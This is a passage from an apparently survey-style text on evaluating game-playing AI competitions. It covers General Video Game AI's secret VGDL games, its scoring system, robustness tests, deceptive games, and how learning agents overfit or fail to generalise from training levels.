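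Training on many levels is at least better than training on a fixed few. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels in Procgen, a later set of games with generated levels, looked competent but had learned almost nothing about the wider range of levels.

The 1,000 test levels in the Mario study came from the same generator as the training levels, so an agent could have scored well on them by relying heavily on that generator's patterns. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and Rodriguez Torrado (2018) tested for this kind of reliance by training agents on generated levels of several arcade-like games and then trying them on levels designed by people. In some of the games, the agents coped well with new levels from the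 same generator. Their success on the human-designed levels depended heavily on how the researchers had built the generator. An evaluator who wants to know how far an agent relies on a generator can likewise add a second test set from another source. The Mario organisers came close to this when they introduced dead ends, but they changed the test for a new round of entries instead of scoring the same programs on both kinds of level.

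### Advice to organisers

The gameplay and learning tracks faded quickly. In 2011 and 2012 neither received the five entries that the organisers required for an official result, although many researchers were using the software in their own papers. A separate track for level generators received 11 entries in 2012. The organisers blamed themselves for much of the decline in the other two tracks. They had no central, up-to-date record of results and entries, and people were confused about which software version and settings each contest had used. This confusion is a serious problem when levels are generated, because a score means little without the settings that produced them.

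The organisers were happier with their decisions to pick a famous game, publish all the code, encourage entrants to publish theirs, and make the interface simple enough for anyone who knew Java to have a program running within five minutes. Togelius (2016) later compared how several contests had fared and made recommendations for organisers in *How to Run a Successful Game-Based AI Competition*.

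Some of this advice conflicts with the aim of keeping a test hidden. The organisers cited the Ms. Pac-Man competition as a better example because its website evaluated programs automatically and kept a league table up to date. Such a table keeps people interested, but it also encourages adaptive overfitting. The organisers can easily use a generator to rank the final entries on fresh seeds, but fresh seeds don't correct for an entry that its author has tuned, over repeated submissions, to the kinds of levels the generator tends to produce.

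Togelius's answer to that problem was to change the games as well as the levels. In *Which games are useful for testing artificial general intelligence?* (2016), he argues that a benchmark should contain many games, preferably ones the developer doesn't know about. He admits he is biased, since he was by then helping to run such a contest. He also allows that work on a single game occasionally produces something of general value, such as Monte Carlo tree search, which came out of research on Go.

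## New secret games for each contest: the planning tracks of General Video Game AI

Togelius was helping to run General Video Game AI, whose organisers wrote ten new games for every round. In the planning tracks, which ran from 2014 to 2018, programs played small arcade games in real time. The programs had a forward model but never received the rules.

### Writing a game in VGDL

The organisers wrote the games in VGDL, a game description language for two-dimensional arcade games that Tom Schaul developed in 2013. A good example is Aliens, a version of Space Invaders whose full description Perez-Liebana, in *VGDL and the GVGAI Framework*, explains line by line. Without the pictures and some details, it comes down to this:

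```
SpriteSet
    base   > Immovable
    avatar > FlakAvatar  stype=shot
    shot   > Missile     orientation=UP
    bomb   > Missile     orientation=DOWN
    alien  > Bomber      stype=bomb  cooldown=3  prob=0.01
    portal > SpawnPoint  stype=alien total=20
InteractionSet
    alien EOS    > turnAround
    base shot    > killBoth    scoreChange=1
    alien shot   > killSprite  scoreChange=2
    avatar alien > killSprite  scoreChange=-1
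    avatar bomb  > killSprite  scoreChange=-1
TerminationSet
    SpriteCounter      stype=avatar  win=False
    MultiSpriteCounter stype1=portal stype2=alien  win=True
LevelMapping
    0 > base
    1 > portal
    A > avatar
```

The sprite set lists the kinds of object in the game. Each capitalised word after the arrow names a behaviour built into the game engine. A FlakAvatar is a player who moves only left and right and can shoot, a Missile flies in a straight line, and a Bomber drops other objects as it moves. The numbers adjust these behaviours. For example, an alien acts once every three frames and has a 1% chance of dropping a bomb each time.

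The interaction set gives the effect of each collision. A shot that hits an alien kills it and earns two points, while a player who touches an alien or a bomb dies and loses a point. EOS stands for the end of the screen, where an alien moves down a row and turns round. The termination set ends the game in a loss when no player is left, and in a win when no portals or aliens are left. (A portal vanishes once it has released its 20 aliens.) The level mapping gives each object a character, so a designer can draw a level in a text editor:

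```
1..............
...............
..000.....000..
.......A.......
```

A second level needs only another drawing, and Perez-Liebana says designers can make a variant of an existing game within minutes. Descriptions are short because the engine already handles movement, shooting and collisions, which a GDL author would have to write out in logic. The drawback is a narrower range of games. Until 2017 everything moved on a grid. Every game also needs a character for the player to control, which makes a game like Tetris awkward to write.

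An entrant's program had no access to this text. At each step it received the score, the time, the available actions, the state of its character, a record of past collisions, and the type and position of every visible object. The types were numbers, so a program could not recognise an alien by its name, as it might have in a GDL game whose names were not obfuscated. But each object also had a category, such as static object, collectible, portal or non-player character, so entrants could write rules about collectibles before seeing the game.

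The program used the forward model to find out what an object did. It could copy the current state, walk its character into an object of type 7 there, and check whether the character died. In games involving chance, the model returned one of the possible outcomes. A program could therefore play well without working out the rules.

### What entrants could try beforehand

Every public, validation and test set had ten games with five levels each. Entrants could run their programs repeatedly on the validation games, but the server hid the games' names. After each contest, the organisers published the validation games, used the old test set as the new validation set, and wrote ten more games for the next test.

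The server played each validation level once, so a provisional score was based on 50 plays. The final test used five plays per level, or 250 in all. Because the final ranking used different games, adaptive overfitting to the validation games did little to improve an entrant's rank. It could even have hurt, by leading entrants to keep changes that had scored well only by chance.

A program had one second to prepare for a game and 40 milliseconds for each move. If it took between 40 and 50 milliseconds, its character stood still for that step, and if it took longer, the organisers disqualified it. A game that had not finished after 2,000 steps counted as a loss, so no game lasted much more than 80 seconds.

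### Points for breadth

For each game, the organisers ranked the programs by the share of plays they won, then by average score, then by time. They gave the first ten places points as in Formula 1 racing: 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1. This system favoured programs that did well in every game over those that excelled in only a few. In a ten-game contest, a program that came first in three games and outside the top ten in the other seven would get 75 points, while one that came fourth in all ten would get 120.

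Programs earn points according to their rank, regardless of the margins between them. Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents*, applied the same rules to six agents that each played Aliens 500 times. Three won every time, so they were ranked by their average scores of 70.6, 69.6 and 65.0. The first agent got 25 points and the second 18, although their scores differed by little more than 1%.

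The tie-breaks mattered most in hard games. If nobody wins a game, the average score decides the order, and if the scores are also tied, the 25 points go to the program that took longest to lose. Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that even the best programs had very low win rates in many games, so programs probably earned some of their points by losing with a higher score or losing more slowly.

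### From tree search to portfolios

Adrien Couëtoux won the first contest, in 2014, with OLETS (open loop expectimax tree search), a relative of Monte Carlo tree search. "Open loop" means the tree stores sequences of actions without the positions they led to. In a game of chance, the same actions can lead to different positions, so the program simulates the sequence afresh each time and collects the results. At the edge of its tree, OLETS reads the game's score instead of playing on at random, as standard Monte Carlo tree search does. It also gives more weight to the best continuation of a move, while the standard method averages over all the continuations it has tried.

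The organisers had also given every entrant a sample program that used plain Monte Carlo tree search. It came third out of 18 programs, counting the organisers' own samples, so at least 12 of the 14 submitted programs ranked below it. Practice on the public games had evidently not helped most entrants much.

The most successful program over the following years was YOLOBOT, by Tobias Joppen, Nils Schroeder and Miriam Moneke. It is a portfolio agent, which contains several algorithms and picks one to suit the game. YOLOBOT first lists the nearest reachable object of each type, then uses the forward model to try the same action several times from the same position. If the results are always the same, it treats the game as deterministic and finds a route to a chosen object using best-first search, which always extends the most promising plan. If the results differ, it uses Monte Carlo tree search,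 which handles randomness better.

Return42, another portfolio agent, also checked whether a game was deterministic. It used A* if so and random walks if not, and evaluated the outcome with a hand-written formula that included the score, the resources collected and the non-player characters.

YBCriber combined a search method called iterated width with a routine for avoiding nearby dangers. In its simplest form, the search keeps a new position only if it makes some fact true for the first time, such as an object of type 3 being in a particular cell. With ten types of object and 300 cells, there are 3,000 such facts, so the search can keep at most 3,000 positions. By comparison, five actions allow almost ten million sequences of ten moves. The method tends to fail on puzzles, which often depend on a combination of facts that are not new individually.

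Perez-Liebana lists these winners for the single-player track:

| Round | Winner | Main method | Plays won | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | OLETS | Tree search | 51.2% | 14 |
| 2015, first | YOLOBOT | Portfolio | 63.8% | 47 |
| 2015, second | Return42 | Portfolio | 35.8% | 48 |
| 2015, third | YBCriber | Iterated width | 39.2% | 50 |
| 2016, first | MaastCTS2 | Tree search | 43.6% | 19 |
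| 2016, second | YOLOBOT | Portfolio | 41.6% | 24 |
| 2017 | YOLOBOT | Portfolio | 42.4% | 25 |
| 2018 | asd592 | Genetic algorithm and search | 39.6% | 10 |

In their survey of the contest, Perez-Liebana and colleagues list the two 2016 winners in the opposite order and credit YOLOBOT with the 2018 title. On either list, the winning program usually lost more often than it won. The percentages don't show whether programs improved over the years, because each round had different games. If the organisers had published the score of one unchanged program on every test set, readers could have told whether higher scores came from better programs or easier games.

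In a study that Perez-Liebana and colleagues summarise, Mark Nelson gave Monte Carlo tree search up to 30 times the normal computing time. Its results improved only slightly, mostly because it lost less often without winning much more. The developer of MaastCTS2 got a larger gain from design changes to tree search, which together raised the sample program's win rate by 17 percentage points in tests on 60 games.

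After the first two editions, the organisers already thought that choosing an algorithm by type of game improved results (Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2016). Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues made the case more systematically in *Matching Games and Algorithms for General Video Game Playing* (2016), by matching features of the games with the agents that played them well. *Ensemble Decision Systems for General Video Game Playing* (2019) describes a later portfolio that used a game's features to predict which of seven programs to use, and outperformed the winners of 2014 and 2015.

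A portfolio's success on secret games rules out task-specific overfitting, but not domain-specific overfitting. YOLOBOT's check for whether a game involves chance works in any game with a forward model. Its method of heading for the nearest object of each type is less general, because it suits arcade games in which the player wins by touching things, and the organisers wrote mostly versions of existing arcade games. Perez-Liebana and colleagues acknowledge that what designers tell their programs to look for depends on the games they know, in which some objects are good, others are bad, and some produce more objects.

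From 2016, a separate track had two programs play the same game at once, without telling them whether they were rivals or partners. OLETS and a program called ToVo2 won at least three of its four rounds between them. Most entrants had their programs assume the other player would move at random, so the organisers learned less about modelling opponents than they had hoped.

### Three rounds, three winners

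The three rounds of 2015 had different test games and three different winners, although YOLOBOT had the highest total over the year. By itself, this is weak evidence that the ranking was unstable. If one program had a 50% chance of winning each round and nine rivals shared the other 50% equally, three rounds would still produce three different winners 42% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because not every winner entered every round.

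Chance affected the rankings in two ways. Each program played each test game only 25 times, so a measured win rate of 40% in one game had a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and luck could easily reverse the order of two similar programs. More plays would have reduced this error, but the ranking would still have depended on which ten games the organisers happened to write.

The figures in the robustness study by Pérez-Liébana and colleagues make it possible to look at the effect of the choice of games almost by itself, because 500 plays per game leave little room for luck. The six agents were OLETS, the three winners of 2015, and two of the organisers' samples. YOLOBOT came first in Aliens but won only 0.2% of its plays in Seaquest, a game about rescuing divers with a submarine. Return42 was the best at Seaquest and the worst at Sheriff, a shooting game. Leaving out one of the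 four games and adding up the published points again gives these results:

| Game left out | Winner | Winner's points |
|---|---|---|
| None | OLETS | 68 |
| Aliens | OLETS | 58 |
| Butterflies | YBCriber | 51 |
| Sheriff | Return42, on a tie-break | 51 |
| Seaquest | OLETS | 53 |

So three of the contest's four champions to that date can win on games from the same small group. Removing one game out of ten would matter less than removing one out of four, but the real contest replaced all ten games each time. Sensitivity to the games, along with some luck, therefore plausibly explains why 2015 had three winners.

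### Winners under altered conditions

Every secret game ran on the same engine, so entrants could rely on the engine's habits even when they knew nothing about the game. Pérez-Liébana and colleagues tested how much the winners had done so. They ran the six agents on the same four games under five altered conditions:

- a penalty of one point for every action
- a discount on the scores that the forward model returned, by a factor of 0.9 for each step ahead, so that points ten steps away counted for about a third of their value
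- noise in both the game and the forward model, replacing the agent's action with a random one 25% of the time
- the same noise in the game only, so that the forward model was too optimistic
- the same noise in the forward model only

These are the average win rates over the four games. OLMCTS is the sample program that uses open-loop Monte Carlo tree search, and RHGA is a sample program that evolves short sequences of actions.

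| Agent | Normal | Penalty | Discount | Noise in both | Noise in game | Noise in model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 89% | 89% | 81% | 50% | 40% | 64% |
| YBCriber | 89% | 95% | 56% | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| OLMCTS | 82% | 83% | 87% | 75% | 69% | 83% |
| Return42 | 82% | 71% | 56% | 51% | 34% | 38% |
| RHGA | 78% | 80% | 81% | 54% | 42% | 57% |
| YOLOBOT | 73% | 73% | 64% | 54% | 50% | 64% |

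When both the game and the model were noisy, OLETS fell from first to last on points. The plain sample agent OLMCTS came first in that condition and in the other two noisy ones. Each figure is based on 2,000 plays, so the changes are far too large to be luck.

Pérez-Liébana and colleagues suggest that agents with simple ways of judging a position handle noise better because they rely on less knowledge about the games. This can't be the whole explanation, because RHGA judges positions with the same function as OLMCTS, yet it lost 24 percentage points when OLMCTS lost eight. Monte Carlo tree search also averages over many simulations, so it probably avoids plans that work only if every step goes right. Baumgarten's Mario program, which jumped at the last pixel, relied on plans of that kind.

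If the competition was meant to test play with a reliable forward model, the winning agents could legitimately depend on one, and their collapse under noise is not a sign of overfitting. But their wins are weaker evidence of general skill, because a modest change that left the games' rules alone was enough to put a free sample agent ahead of all four champions. New games on the unmodified engine would not have revealed this. The study was limited to four games that the agents could mostly win. All four involved chance, so it did not test how noise affects the long plans that YOLOBOT and Return42 make in deterministic games.

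### Games built as traps

Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *Deceptive Games*, kept the engine as it was and wrote games that exploit the shortcuts agents take. An agent that can't search every possibility has to assume something, for example that points now are a sign of more points later. They wrote games in which such assumptions fail, and ran 36 agents ten times on each of 11 levels. A run counted as a success if the agent reached a score that it could get only by avoiding the trap. Six of the levels give an idea of the results:

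| Level | The trap | Successful runs (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| WaferThinMints 1 | Each item is worth a point, but the tenth kills the player | 235 |
| Flower | A flower is worth more to a player who lets it grow | 133 |
| DeceptiCoins 1 | Coins lie close by on one path, more coins further off on the other, and a wall closes behind the player | 116 |
| WaferThinMints 2 | As in level 1, but with an exit that wins the game at once | 48 |
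| SisterSaviour | Killing a hostage pays two points and rescuing one pays one, but only a player who rescues all three can defeat the enemy | 14 |
| DeceptiZelda 1 | A safe exit nearby is worth little, and one beyond dangerous spiders is worth ten points | 4 |

Across all 11 levels, the agents succeeded in 27% of runs, and no agent succeeded on every level. The agents also fell for different traps. A simple greedy search ranked 33rd overall but succeeded in nine out of ten runs of Butterflies, while the top-ranked agent succeeded in only two.

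Some of these failures were reasonable play under the contest's rules, which ranked agents by wins first and score second. An agent that took the exit immediately in WaferThinMints 2 did what the contest rewarded, and in DeceptiCoins 1 both paths lead to a win and differ only in score. Anderson and colleagues were therefore partly testing the agents on a different goal from the one their developers had worked towards. SisterSaviour is a fairer test, because an agent that kills the hostages goes on to lose.

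Anderson and colleagues also point out that their ranking differs from the official ones. IceLab, which had never finished above tenth in the contest, came first. But their ranking counts the levels on which an agent succeeded at least once in ten runs, which is a lenient measure. If all successful runs are counted instead, IceLab still leads with 64 out of 110. The three winners of 2015 come next, YOLOBOT and YBCriber with 55 each and Return42 with 51. They therefore held up rather well against other agents, even though they failed in about half of their runs.

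More seriously, Anderson and colleagues think a designer could write a set of games that would put any given agent last. In a later thesis, *General Video Game Playing using Ensemble Decision Systems*, Anderson (2020) writes that designers can often come up with new problems that defeat the agents without any effort, and that people can usually solve these problems. Anderson proposes agents in which several algorithms each give an opinion on the next move and an arbiter decides. These agents won a wider range of games than others but did worse in some particular games, and they took the top three places for win rate on the deceptive games. Because Anderson had designed both the agents and the deceptive games, this result needs confirmation on someone else's games.

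### Which games tell agents apart

A game that every program wins, or every program loses, takes as much work to write as any other and adds almost nothing to the ranking. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo looked for such games with item response theory, a method from educational testing. They had the results of 23 agents from 2015 on 49 games, with five attempts at each level. They assumed that an agent of ability θ succeeds on a level with probability

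1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the level's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply success depends on ability. If a = 1, an agent whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one that is a unit below it succeeds 27% of the time. If a = 3, the figures are 95% and 5%. If a is negative, stronger agents do worse than weaker ones.

The analysis first had to exclude levels on which all the agents had the same result, including some from 11 named games. Of the 154 levels analysed, six had negative discrimination, meaning that weaker agents were more likely to succeed on them than stronger ones. The lowest value was only −0.19, so the effect was weak. At that value, an agent one unit above the level's difficulty succeeds 45% of the time, and an agent one unit below it succeeds 55% of the time. With 23 agents, a slope that small could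 easily be due to chance.

Stephenson, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *A Continuous Information Gain Measure to Find the Most Discriminatory Problems*, measured instead how much an agent's results in a game reveal about which agent is playing. They collected almost four million plays by 27 agents on 108 games, including six deceptive ones. At the start all 27 agents are equally likely, and it takes log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits of information to identify one. Now suppose that agent 1 has an average result of μ₁ in some game, and that its single results vary around this average with a spread of σ₁. Agent 2, with average μ₂ and spread σ₂, is a plausible explanation for the result μ₁ in proportion to

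exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₁ + σ₂)²)) / (σ₁ + σ₂).

Dividing this quantity by its sum over all 27 agents gives a probability. The game's information gain is 4.75 bits minus the average remaining uncertainty. It is high when the agents' averages are far apart compared with the effect of luck on a single play, and zero when all the agents get identical results.

Stephenson and colleagues picked the most informative game first, then repeatedly added the game that contributed the most information beyond those already picked. The last column of this table gives the remaining uncertainty as a number of equally likely agents.

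| Games used | Information (bits) | Agents still in question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27 |
| Freeway | 1.89 | 7.3 |
| Freeway and Invest | 3.08 | 3.2 |
| The same and Labyrinthdual | 3.82 | 1.9 |
| The same and Tercio | 4.23 | 1.4 |
| The best ten | 4.68 | 1.05 |

Four well-chosen games thus provide most of the information about an agent's identity that all 108 could. Some informative games add little to a set because they resemble others in it. Intersection was the third most informative game by itself, but it was not in the best set of ten, probably because it plays much like Freeway. An organiser who has drafted ten new games could run earlier entries on them and use this measure to find duplicates before the contest.

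A game can separate agents without showing which is better, though. In Invest, the second game chosen and one of the deceptive games, a player spends points in the hope of a larger return. Every agent lost it in these plays, and only their scores varied. The selection also depends on which agents are tested. A new kind of program might struggle with a game on which the old ones all did equally well, and Stephenson and colleagues recommend their short list only for early experiments. In *Towards generating arcade game rules with VGDL*, Nielsen, Barros and colleagues had earlier used differences in performance between algorithms to judge whether a computer-generated game was any good.

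The four million plays also support the suspicion about the three rounds of 2015. Stephenson and colleagues could make nearly any of the 27 agents the winner by choosing which games to include. They could do this because they had seen the results, and organisers writing new games in good faith would not produce such extreme sets. But nobody knows what a representative sample of video games would look like, and Stephenson and colleagues doubt that the contest's library was one.

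### The cost of new games

Each round used up ten games and 50 levels, so the three rounds in 2015 required 30 test games. By July 2019 the library had 140 single-player and 60 two-player games, with 1,000 levels in total. The organisers could write this many only because VGDL made it quick and because they mostly adapted existing games. Both shortcuts made the secret games more alike, and so easier to prepare for in general terms.

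Computers can easily repeat plays of a game, but a more reliable ranking needed more games, and people had to write those. The number of entries fell from 50 in the last round of 2015 to ten in 2018, when the organisers were writing one new game for every program they tested. A track for programs that generate rules might eventually have supplied new games, but it attracted no entries. In the 2018 learning track, for agents without a forward model, the organisers gave up secret games and hid only some of the levels.

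## Two training levels, three hidden ones: the learning track of General Video Game AI

The learning track, which began in 2017, gave agents no forward model, so they had to learn each game by playing it. At each step an agent received the score, the available actions and a picture of the screen. In 2017 it could ask for a list of objects instead of the picture. As before, it never saw the game's VGDL description.

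Planning programs adapted badly to the learning track. YOLOBOT, the most successful planning program, entered the 2017 contest with its own model of what happens when objects collide. The model did not work well, and YOLOBOT finished last of six.

### Five minutes to learn a game

Liu's *Learning in GVGAI* sets out the 2017 rules. The competition used ten games with five levels each, and an agent had five minutes per game to learn on the first three levels. It played each once and then chose which to practise. The organisers then ran it ten times on each of the other two levels, and only those runs counted.

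*Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* (Rodriguez Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues, 2018) reports that the time limit covered only the time the agent spent deciding on moves, so the learning phase could last several hours. An agent that took the full 40 milliseconds over every move got 7,500 moves, which is seven or eight games at the default limit of 1,000 steps, while one that needed a single millisecond got 300,000. That is still under a third of the million frames per game that Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues used in their own tests, and they considered their budget small.

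Liu gives each agent's points and rank on the training set and the test set:

| Agent | Method | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| kkunan | Q-learning | 125 (6th) | 184 (1st) |
| Sample agent | Random moves | 154 (2nd) | 178 (2nd) |
| DontUnderestimateUchiha | Favours moves that have scored well | 149 (3rd) | 158 (3rd) |
| Sample agent | Sarsa | 149 (4th) | 152 (4th) |
| ercumentilhan | Sarsa | 179 (1st) | 134 (5th) |
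| YOLOBOT | Heads for a chosen object | 132 (5th) | 112 (6th) |

Q-learning, like its close relative Sarsa, estimates how many points each action will eventually bring in each situation, and corrects the estimate after every move. The best agent on the training set fell to fifth on the test set, and the worst rose to first. These changes could reflect overfitting, but much of the order may have been luck, since an agent moving at random came second on both sets.

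The learners also scored far below the planners on the same games. In one game, the best planner averaged 216 points and the best learner averaged one. In two of the nine games that counted, no learner beat the random agent's average score. Liu concludes that no entry performed reasonably, and the organisers changed the rules.

### The near-duplicate level

For the 2018 competition, the organisers published three games a month before the deadline. They released two levels of each game for training and kept three more secret. Entrants could train for as long as they liked on whatever computers they had. In the final test, each agent played each hidden level ten times, with 100 milliseconds per move. The hidden levels differed from the training levels only in layout, as in the TORCS races.

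Game 1 was a version of Aliens in which the player can move and shoot in four directions. Game 2 was a puzzle about switching on lights, and game 3 was a modified version of DeceptiCoins, one of the deceptive games. The only two entries came from the same group in Frankfurt. The organisers ran them alongside a random agent, three sample agents based on neural networks, and the planner OLETS, which was allowed to use its forward model.

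One of the sample agents was a DQN (deep Q-network), a neural network that looks at the screen, estimates the future points each action will bring, and improves those estimates by trial and error. Another was a refined DQN. The third, A2C, trains a network to choose actions directly, helped by an estimate of how well the game is going. These are the average scores on the hidden levels of games 1 and 3:

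| Agent | Game 1, level 3 | Game 1, level 4 | Game 1, level 5 | Game 3, level 3 | Game 3, level 4 | Game 3, level 5 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa entry | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Q-learning entry | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Random | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 3 |
| DQN | 61.5 | −1 | 0.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Refined DQN | 36.8 | −1 | −2 | – | – | – | – |
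| A2C | 8.1 | −1 | −2 | – | – | – | – |
| OLETS (planner) | 41.7 | 48.6 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 8.1 | 14 | – |

No learner scored anything in game 2. The three networks could not play game 3 because its levels had screens of different sizes.

The DQN scored 61.5 on level 3 of game 1, beating even the planner. Perez-Liebana and colleagues explain that this hidden level was very similar to level 2, one of the two training levels. On the other two hidden levels, the DQN averaged −1 and 0.3, about the same as random play.

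A near-duplicate of a training level can make memorising look like skill, because the responses an agent learned in training still earn points there, even if they would be useless anywhere else. With only three test levels, one such level can dominate the average. Over all three, the DQN averaged 20.3 points and the random agent −0.1. Without level 3, the DQN averaged −0.35 and the random agent 0.05. Liu credits the sample agents with "outstanding performance on the test levels" of this game, but that is true only of the two DQNs, and only on one of the three levels.

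This was contamination, even though the organisers had kept the level secret. Secrecy doesn't help when a hidden item closely resembles a public one. The contamination is visible in the results only because the organisers published the scores for each level.

The official ranking is no better evidence of learning. The random agent came third, yet it outscored the Q-learning entry on all six levels in the table and the Sarsa entry on four of them. The contest ranked agents by wins before scores, so wins may explain the order, but the published results don't include them. The scores alone give little sign that the two entries gained anything from 48 hours of training.

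Such networks had looked much better in tests on familiar levels. Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues trained the same three kinds on the first level of each of eight games and reported their training scores. In Seaquest, A2C reached 1,200 points, against 638 for the best planner. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, since the learners had hours of practice on each game and the planners had a forward model.

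### Hidden levels made from training levels

The contest ran twice in 2019, and the random agent won one of the two events. In *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) report that the random agent had 158 points and nine wins in 180 plays, while the runner-up had 153 points and 20 wins. They write that the ranking on each level now put average score before wins, so an agent with more than twice as many wins could still finish behind.

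Hu and colleagues suspected that the learners were failing because the hidden levels differed too much from the training levels, and because the agents used raw screenshots. In 2020 the organisers gave all levels of a game the same size and built every hidden level from the training levels, so the resemblance between them, accidental in 2018, was now deliberate. They made one hidden level by changing a single tile, another by changing several tiles, and the last by joining the top half of one training level to the bottom half of the other.

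Even so, the agents rarely won. An entry called Xybb came first with ten wins in 180 plays, and the random agent came second with four. The probability that two equally good agents would differ by at least six wins is over 10%, so the wins alone are weak evidence that Xybb was better than the random agent. None of the other four entries won more than two plays.

Xybb's makers had also trained it on extra levels they made by hand from the training levels, much as the organisers had made the hidden ones. Hu and colleagues, some of whom were organisers of the contest, describe Xybb as a version of their own method.

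Their method gives the agent two views at once, one of the whole level centred on the character and one of only the five-by-five grid of tiles around the character. The idea is that a character's immediate surroundings are more likely to recur in a new level than the whole map is. The method also codes each tile by type instead of using its pixel colours. In later tests, Hu and colleagues trained agents for a million steps on the two training levels of each 2020 game and ran them 20 times on each hidden level.

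The method helped in GoldDigger, a game about collecting jewels and avoiding monsters. Agents trained with PPO, another standard learning algorithm, averaged 96, 51 and 128 points on the three hidden levels when given both views and coded tiles. Those given only the view of the whole level, in pixels, averaged 33, 31 and 7. OLETS, with its forward model, did better than either, at 165, 87 and 193.

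In WaterPuzzle, a maze in which the player fetches a key and takes it to a door, the method did not help. One version had both views and started each practice game from a different place. It won all 40 plays on the two training levels but scored nothing in 60 plays on the hidden ones, including a level that differed from a training level by one tile. Hu and colleagues think the agents had probably learned the winning path through a particular map. A near-copy of a training level therefore inflates a memorising agent's score only if the memorised behaviour still works. That is more likely in a shooting game, where most responses can still work after a small change, than in a maze, where one tile may block the route.

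The 2021 contest received no entries.

### What an agent can learn from two levels

The agents in these studies were small neural networks that learned each game from scratch, so the results are a record of the methods of that time. Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, examined the contest's central difficulty by training three variants of A2C on one or two levels of four games. They trained for 50 million frames, usually three times per condition, and tested each trained agent 20 times on all five levels. These are the win rates of the plain version after training on two levels:

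| Game | Training levels | Wins on training levels | Wins on hidden levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 1 and 2 | 97%, 97% | 22%, 0%, 3% |
| Missile Command | 1 and 2 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 2%, 100% |
| Zelda | 1 and 5 | 72%, 77% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Seaquest | 1 and 2 | 88%, 82% | 70%, 15%, 10% |
| Seaquest | 1 and 4 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

The agent's 100% on a hidden level of Missile Command is misleading because that level has more cities than missiles, so the player always wins. The agent averaged 60% over all five levels, almost entirely from the two levels it had trained on and this hidden one.

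In Seaquest, by contrast, training on just levels 1 and 4 was enough. The player's submarine earns 1,000 points for bringing up four divers at once. Divers appear five times as often on level 4, so the agent had many more chances to discover this reward. Training on level 1 alone gave an average win rate of 55%. Adding level 2 left it at 53%, while adding level 4 instead raised it to 100%, excluding one of the three training runs, in which the agent failed to learn.

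The wrong training level could also hurt the agents' performance. In Zelda, where the player has to fetch a key and reach a door, level 2 has three types of enemy that move in different ways. When level 2 was in the training set, the agents hardly ever won, even on the levels they trained on.

Balla and colleagues conclude that some randomness helps, because an agent then cannot win by repeating a fixed sequence of moves. In Missile Command, which has no randomness, the agents memorised a path. The conclusion is plausible, but four games that differ in many other ways are not a strong test of it.

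Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) built a cleaner case of memorising in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*. They made a simplified Zelda with no enemies or walls. The key and the door were to the left of the character in all 1,190 training levels and to the right in all 1,190 test levels. The agent won every game in training and none in the test, because it had only learned to go left. Having many training levels didn't help, since going left worked in all of them.

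Ye and colleagues then tried to prevent this by rotating the view so that the character always faced upwards. The network could still detect the original orientation from the pixels of the character's rotated picture until they replaced the picture with a plain square.

Ye and colleagues also trained agents on five human-designed levels of the full Zelda and tested them on 45 others. With the ordinary view, the agents won 77% of plays in training and 0.4% in the test. When they centred, rotated and cropped the view, the agents won 66% and 22%. The generalisation gap shrank from 76 points to 44, though part of the change came from worse results in training.

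### Training on generated levels

Another remedy is to give the agent far more levels. Justesen and colleagues wrote level generators for Zelda, Solarfox, Frogs and Boulderdash, and had A2C agents play a new level every time. The generators have a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. One training method kept it fixed, while the other started it at 0 and moved it by 0.01 after each level, up for a win and down for a loss.

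In Zelda, an agent trained on a single human-designed level scored 7 out of a possible 8 points there, but less than zero on three of the other four. Agents trained on generated levels could not memorise a level in this way. The table gives their scores on new generated levels and on the five human-designed levels of each game, as a share of the maximum, for whichever training method worked better:

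| Game | Difficulty in training | Generated levels, hardest setting | Human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | Fixed at 1 | 63% | 62% |
| Zelda | Rising | 66% | 29% |
| Boulderdash | Fixed at 1 | 28% | 14% |
| Frogs | Rising | 57% | 0% |

Skill carried over fully only in Solarfox, where the player collects gems while avoiding bullets and the edges of the screen, and that result comes from a single training run. In Zelda and Boulderdash, the share of levels won fell by about half. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, agents that won 57% of the hardest generated levels never won a human-designed one. Agents learned Frogs only when the difficulty rose gradually, and those trained at the hardest setting throughout won almost no levels.

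To see why, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels per game and measured how similar their layouts were to the human-designed ones. In Boulderdash, all five human-designed levels were unlike anything the generator made, because its levels were more varied and cave-like. One human-designed level of Frogs has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four Frogs levels looked closer to generated ones, and Justesen and colleagues could not say exactly why the agents failed on those too. The Zelda levels did not stand out either, yet scores there fell by half, so similar layouts were evidently not enough to prevent a drop.

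Training on many levels does not always prepare an agent for new levels from the same generator. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that agents in the game CoinRun overfitted even to surprisingly large training sets.

In Zelda, agents trained on four of the human-designed levels averaged 1.9 points on the fifth, while no group trained on generated levels averaged more than 1.0, even though the generator could supply endless new ones. Because this comparison uses only one test level, it is weak evidence that human-designed levels are better practice in general.

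## Reinforcement learning contests with held-out levels and games

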